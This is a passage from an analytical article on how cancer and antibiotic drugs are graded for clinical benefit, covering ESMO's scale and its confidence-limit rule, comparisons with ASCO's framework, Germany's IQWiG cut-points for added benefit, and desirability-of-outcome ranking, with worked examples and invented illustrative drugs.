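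A drug can also reach grade 4, regardless of the medians, if it raises the share of patients alive at two years by at least 10 percentage points, provided that more than 20% of patients have reached two years. The drug receives the highest grade it qualifies for.

The last step adjusts the grade for side effects and quality of life. *Assessing the clinical benefit from medical therapies in CNS malignancies*, a study of brain tumour drugs, describes the 2017 rule. The reader adds one grade if quality of life improves significantly, toxicity falls significantly, or both, up to a maximum of 5. ESMO has a checklist for deciding whether quality-of-life data are good enough to count.

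Two liver cancer treatments show how the steps combine. *ESMO-MCBS v2.0* (Mauro and Serra-Burriel, 2025) lists atezolizumab with bevacizumab at grade 5. The combination extended median survival by 5.8 months, with a confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.85 for the hazard ratio, and delayed the decline in quality of life. Durvalumab with tremelimumab also received a 5, although it extended median survival by only 2.6 months. It raised the share of patients alive at three years by 10.9 percentage points, which earned a 4, and its quality-of-life results added one grade. Under the 2017 cut-points for control medians between 12 and 24 months, the gain in median survival alone would have earned a 2.

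The one-grade adjustment implies a fixed trade-off between quality of life and survival. On the form above, better quality of life counts as much as an increase in added survival from 1.5 to 2 months, or from 2 to 3. Survival gains beyond 3 months don't raise the grade, so a drug that adds 3 months and improves quality of life gets a 5, while one that adds 30 months without evidence on quality of life gets a 4.

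A drug can also lose a grade on the form for progression-free survival if mature data show no survival advantage and the trial found no meaningful improvement in quality of life. ESMO gives the example of olaparib added to bevacizumab for advanced ovarian cancer, which ended at grade 1 after adjustments for serious side effects, no gain in quality of life and no significant gain in survival.

### Testing the confidence-limit rule

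ESMO's instructions explicitly require the lower limit of the confidence interval to meet the cut-point. Because this is the most favourable end, a less precise trial with the same estimate meets the cut-point more easily.

Suppose two trials both find a hazard ratio of 0.75 and an increase in median survival from 9 to 12 months. The first has about 1,100 deaths, which gives a standard error of 0.06 on the log scale and a lower 95% confidence limit of 0.67. The second has about 280 deaths, a standard error of 0.12 and a lower limit of 0.59. The smaller trial meets the 0.65 cut-point and scores 4, while the larger one scores 2. The larger trial doesn't qualify under the late-survival rule either, because at constant death rates two-year survival rises from 16% to 25%, just short of the required 10 points. Only the drug with the weaker evidence would therefore pass the World Health Organization's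 screen.

The smaller trial is more likely to miss significance and so get no grade, but this only partly offsets its advantage. If the true hazard ratio is 0.75, a trial with 280 deaths has about a 67% chance of both reaching significance and passing the 0.65 cut-point. A trial with 1,100 deaths is almost certain to reach significance but has only about a 34% chance of passing.

In a trial with two equal groups and fewer than about 330 deaths, any significant result automatically meets ESMO's 0.65 cut-point for the lower limit of the hazard ratio, so only the gain in months separates good drugs from poor ones. A result is significant if the upper limit is below 1, which puts the estimate at least 1.96 standard errors below zero on the log scale and the lower limit at least 3.92 below. With about 330 deaths, the standard error is 0.11 and the lower limit is therefore 0.65 or less. For the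 0.70 cut-point, which ESMO uses when control patients live longer, the figure is about 480 deaths.

The same arithmetic limits how lenient the rule can be, because a significant trial can pass the 0.65 cut-point only if its estimated hazard ratio is about 0.81 or lower (the square root of 0.65). *Selecting the optimal position of CDK4/6 inhibitors*, the protocol of a breast cancer trial called SONIA, took its target from ESMO's scale, which required a gain of three months and a lower confidence limit of 0.65 or less. The investigators first projected medians of 31 and 28 months and a hazard ratio of 0.85, but no trial with that estimate could be both significant and within the limit. To meet both of ESMO's requirements, they adjusted the death and progression rates assumed in the sample-size calculation.

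ESMO has a reasonable argument for using the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval. If a drug's true hazard ratio is exactly 0.65, about half of all trials will produce an estimate above 0.65, and a rule based on the estimate would mark the drug down in those trials because of chance. The lower limit is above 0.65 in only 2.5% of trials. *Are Quality of Randomized Clinical Trials and ESMO-Magnitude of Clinical Benefit Scale* gives similar reasoning, that the rule avoids penalising treatments whose results are plausibly consistent with the desired effect, and that the separate rule on absolute gain then penalises treatments with a trivial benefit.

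The table below shows how both parts apply to four liver cancer drugs. The last column gives the grade each drug would get if the estimate had to meet the cut-points.

| Drug | Gain, months | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Published grade | Grade from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorafenib | 2.8 | 0.69 (0.55–0.87) | 3 | 2 |
| Regorafenib | 2.8 | 0.63 (0.50–0.79) | 3 | 3 |
| Cabozantinib | 2.2 | 0.76 (0.63–0.92) | 3 | 1 |
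| Ramucirumab | 1.2 | 0.71 (0.53–0.95) | 1 | 1 |

Ramucirumab's hazard ratio has a lower limit of 0.53, well below the cut-point, so only the absolute rule keeps it at grade 1. The absolute rule does not lower the grade of cabozantinib, which has the same grade as regorafenib despite having the weakest hazard ratio of the four.

The absolute rule is a weaker safeguard when patients live longer. At constant death rates, a gain of three months requires a hazard ratio of 0.63 if control patients live 5 months, but 0.79 is enough if they live 11. ESMO allows for chance in the drug's favour when it judges the hazard ratio, but it takes the gain in months as observed, so sorafenib and regorafenib both miss the top band by 0.2 months, about six days.

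Critics have called the use of the confidence interval's lower limit too permissive. According to *Metabolic Singularities in Microsatellite-Stable Colorectal Cancer*, a review of bowel cancer treatment, fewer trials reach the higher grades when the point estimate is used instead. In *A Comparison of Additional Benefit Assessment Methods for Time-to-Event Endpoints*, Büsch, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) simulated trials with hazard ratios from 0.30 to 0.90, 10,000 for each combination of settings, and graded the statistically significant ones by the survival rules alone. ESMO's rules gave 79% of them a 4, the highest grade possible before adjustments. The share was about 90% when the true effect was larger or smaller than the one assumed in planning the trial.

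The 79% overstates what happens in practice, because half of the simulated range lies below 0.60 and real trials rarely report effects that large. Büsch and colleagues think the problem is that the cut-points are too easy to meet, not that the scale uses the lower limit. Their earlier work found that the lower limit separated the drugs that deserved a top grade from the rest better than the alternatives did. Stricter cut-points would reduce the number of top grades, but the smaller of two trials with the same estimate would still have the advantage at any cut-point.

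### Version 2.0

The 2025 revision kept the confidence-limit rule. In *ESMO-Magnitude of Clinical Benefit Scale version 2.0 (ESMO-MCBS v2.0)*, Cherny, Oosting and colleagues (2025) considered 17 problems and made 13 amendments. The main changes concern late survival, side effects and treatments intended to cure.

A drug now gets credit for late survival only if enough patients are still in the trial at that point. Mauro and Serra-Burriel put the minimum at 20% of those randomised. In the trial of durvalumab with tremelimumab, 26% were still in the trial. Regorafenib fell from grade 4 to grade 3 under the stricter criteria, probably for this reason, since its gain of 2.8 months had always been in the range for grade 3.

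For treatments intended to cure, the scale now carries separate notes for acute and persistent toxicity, which don't lower the grade. Sjoukje Oosting, who chairs the working group, explained in The ASCO Post's *ESMO Releases Version 2.0 of the Magnitude of Clinical Benefit Scale* that patients differ in how much toxicity they will accept for a chance of cure. This approach is sound because the scale's designers can't know how much weight a patient would give to toxicity. For advanced cancer, however, ESMO made the toxicity penalties harsher, for example by counting how many patients stopped treatment because of side effects.

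Curative treatments that delay the cancer's return can now earn a grade even if mature data show no significant gain in survival, whereas before they counted as having no evaluable benefit. Treatments with a very small gain in disease-free survival get less credit than they did. Oosting acknowledged in ESMO Daily Reporter's *The updated ESMO-MCBS captures the evolving treatment landscape and patient priorities* that users still consider the curative grades too lenient, and the working group is reviewing them. The group is also looking for a way to credit treatments that narrowly miss non-inferiority in a trial but have clear advantages for patients.

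Cherny and colleagues report that the amendments "changed the scoring" of 85 of 353 studies (24%), but changed the scores of only 13.6%. About 37 studies (10.5%) were downgraded and about 11 (3.1%) upgraded, 48 in all. The other 37 of the 85 most likely gained a toxicity note and kept their grade. Such notes now appear on 45.5% of the curative studies.

A revised boundary can change a grade without any new data. The invented cancer drug has a control median of exactly 12 months, a gain of 4 months and a lower limit of 0.57. It got a 4 on the 2017 sheet for short survival, which covered medians up to and including 12 months. The 2025 sheet covers only medians below 12 months, so the drug moves to the next sheet. The 2017 version of that next sheet required a gain of 5 months for a 4, and by that standard the drug gets a 3.

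Mauro and Serra-Burriel welcome the revision but list problems it leaves unsolved. The scale still depends on a single hazard ratio, which describes a trial poorly if the effect changes over time, as it often does with immunotherapy. They would add the restricted mean survival time, the average time patients live within a fixed period, such as the first three years. This measure doesn't assume a constant effect, and patients can understand it. They also want rules for trials in which control patients switch to the new drug, which hides part of its benefit, and for trials in which patients drop out for reasons related to their health.

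### Both scales on the same trials

ASCO and ESMO compared their scales in a joint project, which Richard Schilsky, then ASCO's chief medical officer, described in The ASCO Post interview *Assessing the Clinical Utility of ASCO’s and ESMO’s Value Frameworks*. Researchers scored 102 comparisons from 97 randomised trials in advanced cancer on ESMO's 2017 version and ASCO's 2016 version. The scales agreed on about two-thirds of the comparisons and disagreed on 37. The rank correlation was 0.68, where 1 means that both scales put the treatments in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

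The two scales disagreed mainly because they treat absolute gains, late survival and toxicity differently. When a trial reports a hazard ratio, ASCO scores survival on that alone, while ESMO also requires a gain in months. The societies also set different conditions for late survival. For toxicity, ASCO counts every side effect, while ESMO moves the grade by a step.

Two invented drugs show how far this can go, assuming constant death rates and equal side effects.

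| | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| Median survival, control and drug | 2.5 and 3.8 months | 20 and 25 months |
| Hazard ratio for death | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| ASCO score | 35 + 20 for late survival = 55 | 20 |
| ESMO grade, 2017 cut-points | 1 | 4 (in a trial with 500 deaths) |

Drug X adds about six weeks of life and drug Y adds five months. ASCO's score puts X far ahead because it measures the benefit relative to a short life expectancy. ESMO's grade puts Y ahead, partly because of the lower-limit rule, since Y's estimate of 0.80 would not meet a cut-point of 0.70 on its own.

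Schilsky saw no reason for the two results to be the same. ASCO designed its score for a doctor and patient choosing a treatment, and ESMO designed its scale for health policy. He also suspected that some earlier studies had found little agreement because the people scoring the trials made mistakes. He worried that groups might publish whichever score looked better. In the joint project, ASCO's developers did the ASCO scoring, which may be one reason the agreement was higher than in earlier studies.

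*Do the American Society of Clinical Oncology Value Framework*, a study of 109 trials behind drug approvals between 2006 and August 2015, found much less agreement. At least two reviewers scored each trial. The correlation with ESMO's grades was 0.36 for ASCO's first version and 0.17 for the revised version, which replaced benefit bands with a formula. The confidence interval for the second correlation included zero.

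The same reviewers compared the scales with two outside measures, beginning with the quality-adjusted life years that health agencies had estimated for each drug.

| Correlation with quality-adjusted life years | ASCO 2015 | ASCO 2016 | ESMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK agency (NICE) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Canadian agency (pCODR) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The second measure was the agencies' funding recommendations, and no scale was significantly associated with them. This counts less against the scales than it might seem, because both agencies consider cost, so they can recommend a modest drug at a low price and reject a better one that costs too much. The weak link with quality-adjusted life years is the more serious result, because those figures contain no prices and combine the same two things the scales try to measure, longer life and better life.

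### Which scale is stricter

Researchers often report the share of treatments that each scale rates as substantial. *Assessing Clinical Value of New Treatment Strategies* (Seghers, Mandó and colleagues, 2025) reports these shares for 90 phase III trials presented at ASCO's 2022 annual meeting, and *Clinical benefit of cancer drugs approved in Switzerland 2010–2019* reports them for Swiss approvals. In *What determines value*, Ou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored drugs for advanced digestive cancers in China. The last row below covers the 54 treatments in their table that have a score on both scales.

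| Trials | Substantial on ESMO's scale | Substantial on ASCO's score |
|---|---|---|
| ASCO meeting, 2022 | 61% of 54 | 20% of 50 |
| Swiss approvals, 2010–2019 | 39% of 100 | 51% of 86 |
| Digestive cancers, China | 43% of 54 | 33% of 54 |

ESMO's scale is three times as lenient as ASCO's in the first row but stricter in the second, so neither is more lenient overall. The comparison also depends heavily on the cut-off researchers choose for ASCO's score. Ou and colleagues used 38.2 points, taken from their earlier research, and 18 treatments passed. At 45 points, only 8 would have passed. Everolimus for a pancreatic tumour passed with 38.3 points, while camrelizumab with chemotherapy for oesophageal cancer failed with 38.1.

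Ou and colleagues found 12 treatments with substantial benefit on both scales. Their table has 15 such rows because it lists three drug combinations twice, once under each drug. The scales agree on whether the benefit is substantial for 43 of the 54 treatments. They disagree on sintilimab with chemotherapy for stomach cancer, for example, which scored 43 on the ASCO scale, largely for long-term survival, and 2 on the ESMO scale.

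Of the 90 trials from the ASCO meeting, ESMO's scale could not grade 36 and ASCO's could not grade 40, mostly because the results weren't significant. Seghers and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and found 0.48, which they call moderate. Because the yes rate was 61% on one scale and 20% on the other, kappa on the yes-or-no question could hardly exceed 0.3. The 0.48 therefore probably counts it as agreement when neither scale could grade a trial, and such agreement is little evidence that the scales measure benefit alike.

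### What agreement can prove

Both scales start from the same hazard ratio in the same published trial. If the trial used an outdated control treatment or enrolled too few patients to reveal a rare harm, the flaw affects both scores, which can then agree and still be wrong. The agencies' estimates of quality-adjusted life years are only partly independent, because they also rely heavily on the trials.

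The correlation between two scales also depends on how varied the trials are. In the simulation by Büsch and colleagues, the correlation between ASCO's score and ESMO's grades was 0.68 over the whole range of hazard ratios. Among trials designed for the same hazard ratio, it was negligible or low, except when that ratio was near 0.80. Two scales can therefore both separate very good drugs from poor ones and still disagree about drugs of similar merit, which are the drugs a doctor or health service is more likely to need help comparing.

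The popular cut-off of 45 points for ASCO's score also comes from the joint project, where researchers looked for the scores that best matched ESMO's grades. When later studies use this cut-off and find agreement with ESMO, the agreement is partly a result of how the cut-off was chosen. Büsch and colleagues matched the scales on simulated trials, without most of ASCO's bonus points, and found that 24 points corresponded to an ESMO grade of 4.

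Disagreement needs the same care, because two people can grade one trial differently on the same scale. Mauro and Serra-Burriel found that lenvatinib for liver cancer had no evaluable benefit, since survival was non-inferior but neither quality of life nor toxicity improved. Ou and colleagues gave it a 3. ESMO's form allows a 3 when a non-inferior treatment improves some pre-specified symptoms but not overall quality of life, so different readings of the symptom data would be enough to explain the different grades.

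## Germany's bands for added benefit

ASCO and ESMO each give a treatment a single result. In Germany, the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) grades each outcome of a new drug separately, from survival to mild side effects, and then weighs the grades in a written judgment. It has done this since 2011, when a law began requiring an early comparison with standard treatment for nearly every new drug.

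The manufacturer submits a dossier of evidence and IQWiG assesses it. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), on which doctors, hospitals and health insurers sit, decides after written comments and a hearing, as *Ten years of German benefit assessment* describes. Price negotiations follow. The committee can find that a drug's added benefit is major, considerable or minor, or that it exists but can't be quantified. It can also find that the manufacturer hasn't proved any added benefit, or that the drug is less beneficial than the standard treatment. A government regulation describes the major, considerable and minor grades in phrases such as a "moderate increase in survival time". It gives no numbers, so IQWiG had to choose them.

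### The cut-points

IQWiG's *General Methods* (2025) contains the current rules. The assessor first decides how certain it is that an effect exists, then grades its size, and finally weighs all the graded outcomes together. The size depends on a relative risk (the share of patients with an event in one group divided by the share in the other) or a hazard ratio. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval has to be below these figures:

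| Grade | Death from any cause | Severe symptoms or side effects, and quality of life | Milder symptoms or side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 0.85 | 0.75, and a risk of at least 5% in one group | not available |
| Considerable | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Minor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The assessor uses the same table for benefits and harms, always dividing so that the ratio is below 1. A side effect that doubles from 5% to 10% therefore gets a ratio of 0.5 in favour of the standard treatment. For questionnaire scores, the assessor counts the patients who improved by a set amount. If the company hasn't supplied that count, the assessor uses the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations, with separate cut-points.

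Germany's bands use the upper limit of the interval, the end least favourable to the drug, whereas ESMO uses the most favourable end. The two scales therefore rank the two trials compared earlier in opposite order, although both trials found a hazard ratio of 0.75. Under the German bands, the trial with 1,100 deaths has an upper limit of 0.84 and earns a major grade for survival, while the one with 280 deaths has an upper limit of 0.948 and earns a considerable grade. On ESMO's scale, the larger trial got a 2 and the smaller one a 4.

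The German bands also separate drugs that ESMO grades the same. Regorafenib, sorafenib and cabozantinib all have an ESMO grade of 3 for liver cancer. Regorafenib's survival result would be major (upper confidence limit 0.79), and those of sorafenib (0.87) and cabozantinib (0.92) would be considerable.

IQWiG prefers ratios because an absolute difference depends on how ill the control patients are and when the investigators count events. If only 1% of control patients have an event, no drug can lower the risk by more than one percentage point. Only the 5% condition in the table depends on the absolute risk.

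### From an assumed effect to a cut-point

IQWiG calculated its cut-points from the true effect that a drug in each grade should have. Guido Skipka and colleagues published the reasoning in a statistics journal in 2016, and it also appears in the methods paper.

The calculation starts with a relative risk of 0.50 for death, which a study of cancer trials had proposed as the mark of a breakthrough. IQWiG took this as the true effect of a drug with a major survival benefit. The cut-point can't also be 0.50, because even if the true ratio is 0.50, the upper end of the interval falls below 0.50 in only 2.5% of trials. Senn (2025), in *Relevant significance*, makes the general point that the standard for judging a result has to be more modest than the effect used to plan the trial. IQWiG worked out how much more modest in three steps:

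1. Plan an imaginary trial large enough to have a 90% chance (its power) of showing a significant benefit if the true relative risk is 0.50.
2. Assume that the company has run two such trials and pool them, which doubles the number of patients.
3. Find the cut-point that the upper limit of the pooled interval has the same 90% chance of falling below.

A shortcut with logarithms gives a cut-point of 0.82, close to the 0.85 that IQWiG got from a statistics program's formula after rounding. For 90% power, the true effect has to lie 3.24 standard errors from no effect. The logarithm of 0.50 is −0.69, so the standard error of one trial is 0.69/3.24 = 0.21. Pooling two trials reduces it to 0.15. The cut-point then lies 3.24 × 0.15 = 0.49 above −0.69, at −0.20, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.82.

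For the other grades, IQWiG divided the range from 0 to 1 into sixths and assigned each grade one of them as its true effect. It rounded the cut-points to multiples of 0.05. IQWiG could find no published proof that the program's formula was valid, so it later checked the cut-points by simulating 50,000 trials for each combination of true effect, control-group risk and candidate cut-point. The conference abstract *Proving clinical relevance of effects in meta-analyses of binary data* reports that such cut-points depend somewhat on control-group risk, and much more for odds ratios, which is why IQWiG uses relative risks.

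The last column below shows the median result among drugs that received each grade.

| Outcome and grade | Cut-point | True effect assumed | True effect needed, by simulation | Median result in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, major | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.53–0.58 | 0.54 |
| Death, considerable | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.70 |
| Severe, major | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.24–0.38 | 0.24 |
| Severe, considerable | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.49 |
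| Milder, considerable | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.34–0.48 | 0.35 |
| Milder, minor | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.58 |

The assumed and simulated effects agree well for cut-points near 1, but for major effects on severe outcomes, the assumed effect is 0.17 and the simulated effect is 0.38. IQWiG calls the simulated requirements slightly more moderate, which understates this difference.

### How the cut-points worked in practice

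IQWiG's *Methods for determining the extent of added benefit of new drugs* (2024) covers all of the institute's assessments from 2011 to 2022, which contain 1,747 graded outcomes, more than three quarters of them from cancer drugs. IQWiG graded the survival benefit as major 45 times, and in 62% of those cases the estimated effect was weaker than the assumed 0.50. In 29%, the whole confidence interval lay above 0.50, so the trial had practically ruled out a halving of deaths.

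IQWiG concluded that any revision should focus on the highest grades. But part of the shortfall comes from comparing the results with the original assumptions. In the simulations, the 0.85 cut-point required a true effect of only 0.53 to 0.58, and the median result of 0.54 lies in that range. For major effects on severe outcomes, three quarters of the results were 0.38 or lower, which is strong enough to meet the requirement in the simulations.

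The size of the trial matters more. A trial with 200 deaths needs a hazard ratio of about 0.64 or lower for a major survival grade, but a trial with 800 deaths needs only 0.74 or lower. In IQWiG's records, major survival grades from larger trials also tended to rest on weaker effects. IQWiG suggested discussing a second condition, that the lower limit must be below the assumed effect. A drug would then need a ratio of 0.57 or lower with 800 deaths, but 0.64 would still be enough with 200. The rule would stop large trials from earning the top grade with modest effects, but it would also require a stronger result from the trial with better evidence.

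IQWiG said in *Determining the extent of added benefit of new drugs in dossier assessments* (2024) that it would consider whether to revise the method. The methods paper of December 2025 kept the same cut-points.

### One study or several

The assessor reports the size of each effect and how certain it is that the effect exists. The levels of certainty, from strongest to weakest, are proof, indication and hint. The level depends on the type of study and on whether other studies confirm the result.

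| Evidence, with a significant effect | One study | Two or more studies, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised, low risk of bias | Indication | Proof |
| Randomised, high risk of bias | Hint | Indication |
| Not randomised | None | Hint |

If the studies differ too much to pool, the assessor checks whether they show effects in the same direction. Clear agreement gives the same level as a pooled result, and moderate agreement gives one level less. The assessor can also lower the level if, for example, the study has serious design faults or its patients differ from those treated in Germany, and can raise it if the effect is very large.

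A single study can provide proof in exceptional cases. It should have about 1,000 patients in each group, at least 10 centres, a p-value below 0.001, and consistent results across subgroups such as centres. The company also has to supply the full study report. In IQWiG's review, 89% of the graded outcomes came from a single study, so most drugs have only one trial.

### Weighing the grades in words

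In the last step, the assessor compares the positive and negative grades and argues for an overall result, without using points or weights. According to IQWiG, "a strict formalization is not possible" at this stage, because nobody has yet found an adequate general rule for the value judgements involved.

The cut-points already weight outcomes by severity. A result with an upper limit of 0.92 is rated considerable for death and minor for severe side effects, and gets no rating for milder ones. The rules don't specify whether a considerable gain in survival then carries the same weight as a considerable rise in severe side effects. An assessor who gives survival priority again when comparing the two counts its importance twice.

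The trial of the invented cancer drug had 120 patients in each group, so if its risk of bias is low, every significant effect counts as an indication.

| Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) | Favours | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.75 (0.57–0.99) | Drug | Minor |
| Severe infection | 0.40 (0.16–0.996) | Standard care | Minor |
| Lasting nerve damage, if severe | 0.33 (0.18–0.61) | Standard care | Major |
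| Lasting nerve damage, if milder | 0.33 (0.18–0.61) | Standard care | Considerable |

An assessor could hardly find an added benefit here, although the drug scored higher on the 20-point scale, 11 points to 10. Survival had 12 of the 20 points and nerve damage only 2. In the German table, the survival gain gets the lowest grade because the trial is small, and nerve damage gets a high grade because it triples.

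The grades would change in a larger trial even if the ratios stayed the same. With four times as many patients and deaths, the upper limit for death would be 0.86, so the survival grade would rise from minor to considerable and narrowly miss major. The upper limit for infections would fall to 0.63, and their grade would rise from minor to major.

The assessor also has to decide whether to compare the patients who have an outcome or those who don't. The table compares patients with nerve damage. Comparing those without it (70% against 90%) gives a ratio of 0.78 with an upper limit of 0.89, which lowers the rating for severe nerve damage from major to considerable. IQWiG makes this choice case by case, according to the outcome and the disease.

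Data on harms are often weaker than data on survival. Many cancer trials stop recording side effects 30 days after a patient stops treatment, so one group may be observed for much longer than the other. Such results generally can't dominate IQWiG's overall conclusion.

### Criticisms and replies

IQWiG's *Dokumentation und Würdigung der Stellungnahmen zur „Aktualisierung einiger Abschnitte der Allgemeinen Methoden“* (2013) answers 27 comments on a draft that included the cut-points. Several commenters objected that IQWiG had set the cut-points without justification or evidence. IQWiG replied that some arbitrary values are unavoidable in any rulebook, and gave the usual 5% significance level as an example. That is a reason for having a fixed cut-point, but it doesn't explain why IQWiG chose 0.85 over 0.80.

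Another commenter thought three groups of outcomes were too few to cover so many different diseases. IQWiG answered that the groups follow mainly from the law and that the commenter had proposed no alternative.

One comment asked IQWiG to adjust its certainty levels because new drugs usually have few studies, often only one. IQWiG called this illogical, since a lack of evidence doesn't make a conclusion more certain. That is sound for the certainty levels, but the calculation behind the cut-points is also a problem for drugs with one study, because it assumes two pooled trials. Suppose a drug's true ratio is 0.50, which meets IQWiG's definition of a major survival benefit. By the logarithmic shortcut, the drug has only about a 70% chance of receiving a major grade from a single trial with 90% power to detect that ratio. With 80% power, which is common, the chance is about 57%.

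A newer dispute concerns drugs with only a few trials. The 2025 methods paper introduced a Bayesian method for pooling very few studies, which combines their results with prior assumptions about how much studies tend to differ. HTA ESIG (2025), a special interest group on health technology assessment, expected the draft version to reduce statistical power and so lower the grades. Only 10% of the graded outcomes in IQWiG's review came from pooled trials, so the change would affect few drugs unless companies start running more trials per drug.

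### How often the final decision differs

The G-BA has never adopted IQWiG's cut-points. When commenters raised this in 2013, IQWiG replied that the two bodies had still reached the same grade in most cases.

Charles River Associates (2019), a consultancy, compared the two bodies on 242 assessments of drugs other than those for rare diseases, up to January 2019. In 48% of them, neither body found an added benefit for any group of patients, and in 36% both found one. In the remaining 39 (16%), presumably only one body did. These figures don't show how often both bodies found a benefit but graded it differently. *Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Differences in AMNOG Outcomes*, an abstract from the same consultancy by Dehnen, Petry and colleagues, gives 283 assessments for the same period, so the percentages may depend on how the analysts counted.

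The committee often has more information than IQWiG had. According to Charles River Associates, companies can submit new data or analyses after IQWiG has judged the originals unsuitable, and medical societies can defend the choice of outcomes or comparison treatment at the hearing.

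## Ranking whole patient outcomes in antibiotic trials

The American, European and German schemes work from group results, such as the share of patients alive at two years or the share with severe diarrhoea. Group results don't show whether the same patients had both the benefits and the harms. In the trial of the invented cancer drug, 15 patients on the drug had a severe infection and 36 had lasting nerve damage, so the number with at least one of these harms could be anywhere from 36 to 51.

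Hamasaki, He and colleagues (2025), in *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research*, give a starker example. A drug helps 50 of 100 patients, and 50 of the 100 have a side effect that matters as much as the benefit. If the same 50 patients had both, nobody had a net benefit and the drug is worthless. If the other 50 had the side effect, half of the patients benefited without harm, and the drug is good, provided doctors can identify the right patients. The separate rates of benefit and harm are 50% in both cases, so any score that adds them up is the same too.

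Until doctors can pick out the people who will benefit, each patient who takes the good drug has a 50% chance of recovering without harm and a 50% chance of being harmed without recovering, so a cautious patient might well refuse it.

Desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR) assesses each patient's benefits and harms together. The biostatistician Scott Evans and colleagues proposed it in 2015, and it has spread mainly through the Antibacterial Resistance Leadership Group (ARLG), a research network funded by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Investigators place each patient in one of a few categories, ordered from most to least desirable overall result, and compare the treatment groups on those categories.

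Antibiotic trials particularly needed a way to rank whole outcomes, because most of them try to show that a new drug is non-inferior to an old one on a single yes-or-no measure of clinical success. Kinamon, Gopinath and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploration of a Potential Desirability of Outcome Ranking Endpoint* that a "failure" in trials of abdominal infections can be a death or a switch to another antibiotic, which the patient may not even notice.

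### The DORI-05 trial

DORI-05 was a randomised, double-blind trial of the antibiotics doripenem and levofloxacin for complicated urinary tract and kidney infections. Hamasaki and colleagues reanalysed it with categories that ARLG had designed for such infections. They counted three kinds of bad event other than death: no clinical response, an infectious complication, and a serious adverse event. Each group had 374 patients.

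| Category | Doripenem | Levofloxacin |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, no events | 263 | 253 |
| Alive, one event | 93 | 111 |
| Alive, two events | 16 | 9 |
| Alive, three events | 1 | 1 |
| Dead | 1 | 0 |

To compare the groups, the analyst pairs every patient on one drug with every patient on the other and notes who had the better category:

DOOR probability = (pairs won + half of the pairs tied) ÷ all pairs

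The DOOR probability is the chance that a random patient on one drug does better than a random patient on the other, with ties split evenly, so 50% means that neither drug has the advantage. In DORI-05, comparing each of the 374 doripenem patients with each of the 374 patients on the other drug gives 139,876 pairs. The doripenem patient did better in 32,769 pairs, did worse in 30,100 and tied in 77,007, so the DOOR probability is 51.0% (95% confidence interval 47.6% to 54.3%).

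DOOR probabilities look small to readers used to other measures. For a yes-or-no outcome, the probability is 50% plus half the difference between the two groups in percentage points, so a drug that cut deaths from 20% to 10% would score only 55% on mortality.

The separate analyses of DORI-05 favor different drugs. Doripenem had significantly fewer clinical failures than levofloxacin (81 against 113), but significantly more of its patients had infectious complications (23 against 5). It also had more serious adverse events (25 against 14). The non-fatal events add up to 129 for doripenem and 132 for levofloxacin, which is why the ranking shows so little difference between the drugs. The ranking counts one infectious complication as exactly as bad as one clinical failure.

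Small benefits can also add up. Hamasaki and colleagues reanalysed a trial of remdesivir in patients hospitalised with COVID-19 and found no significant effect on deaths, mechanical ventilation or serious adverse events taken separately. But all three favoured the drug, and the DOOR probability was significantly above 50%, at 53.3% (50.8% to 55.9%).

The DOOR probability alone can still fail to distinguish the two drugs in the 100-patient example. Suppose untreated patients neither recover nor suffer side effects, and that this outcome shares the middle category with recovery plus a side effect. The worthless drug puts everyone in the middle category, so every pair is a tie and the DOOR probability is 50%. The good drug has the better outcome in half of its pairs and the worse outcome in the other half, so its DOOR probability is also 50%. Hamasaki and colleagues acknowledge that 50% doesn't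 mean the two groups have the same spread of results. The table of categories shows the difference, so it should always appear beside the probability.

### Partial credit

A ranking shows that two events are worse than one, but not by how much. Partial credit shows how much worse by giving each category a number of points. The best category gets 100, death gets 0, and the analyst chooses the points in between and compares the groups' average scores.

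This is a point scale like those in earlier sections, except that it sorts whole patients into bands. That removes one weakness of the additive model, because a patient with two events gets a score chosen for that combination, which doesn't have to equal the sum of two separate penalties.

In DORI-05, let a be the points for one event and b the points for two. Doripenem has 10 more patients with no events, 18 fewer with one and 7 more with two. One patient in each group had three events, so the points for that category cancel out. Doripenem's lead is therefore:

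(1000 − 18a + 7b) ÷ 374

The table shows the lead under four sets of points, which the developers call grading keys. The last column gives the half-width of the lead's 95% confidence interval.

| Points for one, two and three events | Doripenem average | Levofloxacin average | Doripenem's lead | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40, 20 | 87.01 | 86.47 | 0.53 | ±2.9 |
| 75, 50, 25 | 91.18 | 91.18 | 0 | ±2.0 |
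| 80, 60, 40 | 92.89 | 92.94 | −0.05 | ±1.7 |
| 99, 98, 97 | 99.39 | 99.65 | −0.26 | ±0.5 |

With equally spaced points, the drugs tie exactly. The scoring keys on either side of the equally spaced one favour different drugs, by 0.53 points and by 0.05, and both differences are far smaller than the margin of error. A trial would need roughly 11,000 patients in each group for a difference of 0.53 points to be statistically significant.

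The tipping boundary is the set of keys at which the lead switches from one drug to the other. Here it is the line a = (1000 + 7b) ÷ 18, where a is the points for one event and b the points for two. If two events are worth 40 points, doripenem leads as long as one event is worth less than about 71. If two events are worth 60, the limit is about 79. The boundary matters most when a trial is large enough for a lead on either side to be significant. In DORI-05, no key that keeps the categories in order gives either drug a significant lead.

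By choosing the points, the analyst also decides how much a death weighs against other events. If one event is worth 80 points, a patient who has one loses 20 points and a patient who dies loses 100, so one death weighs the same as five patients having one event each. If one event is worth 60, a death weighs the same as two and a half such patients. Hardly anyone would accept either ratio for a urinary infection, where the event may be a treatment failure that a second antibiotic fixes. A more believable key puts one event in the high nineties, as in the last row. Levofloxacin leads whenever one event is worth more than 91 points, whatever the points for two, but under a key like 99, 98, 97 almost the whole lead comes from one death in 374 patients.

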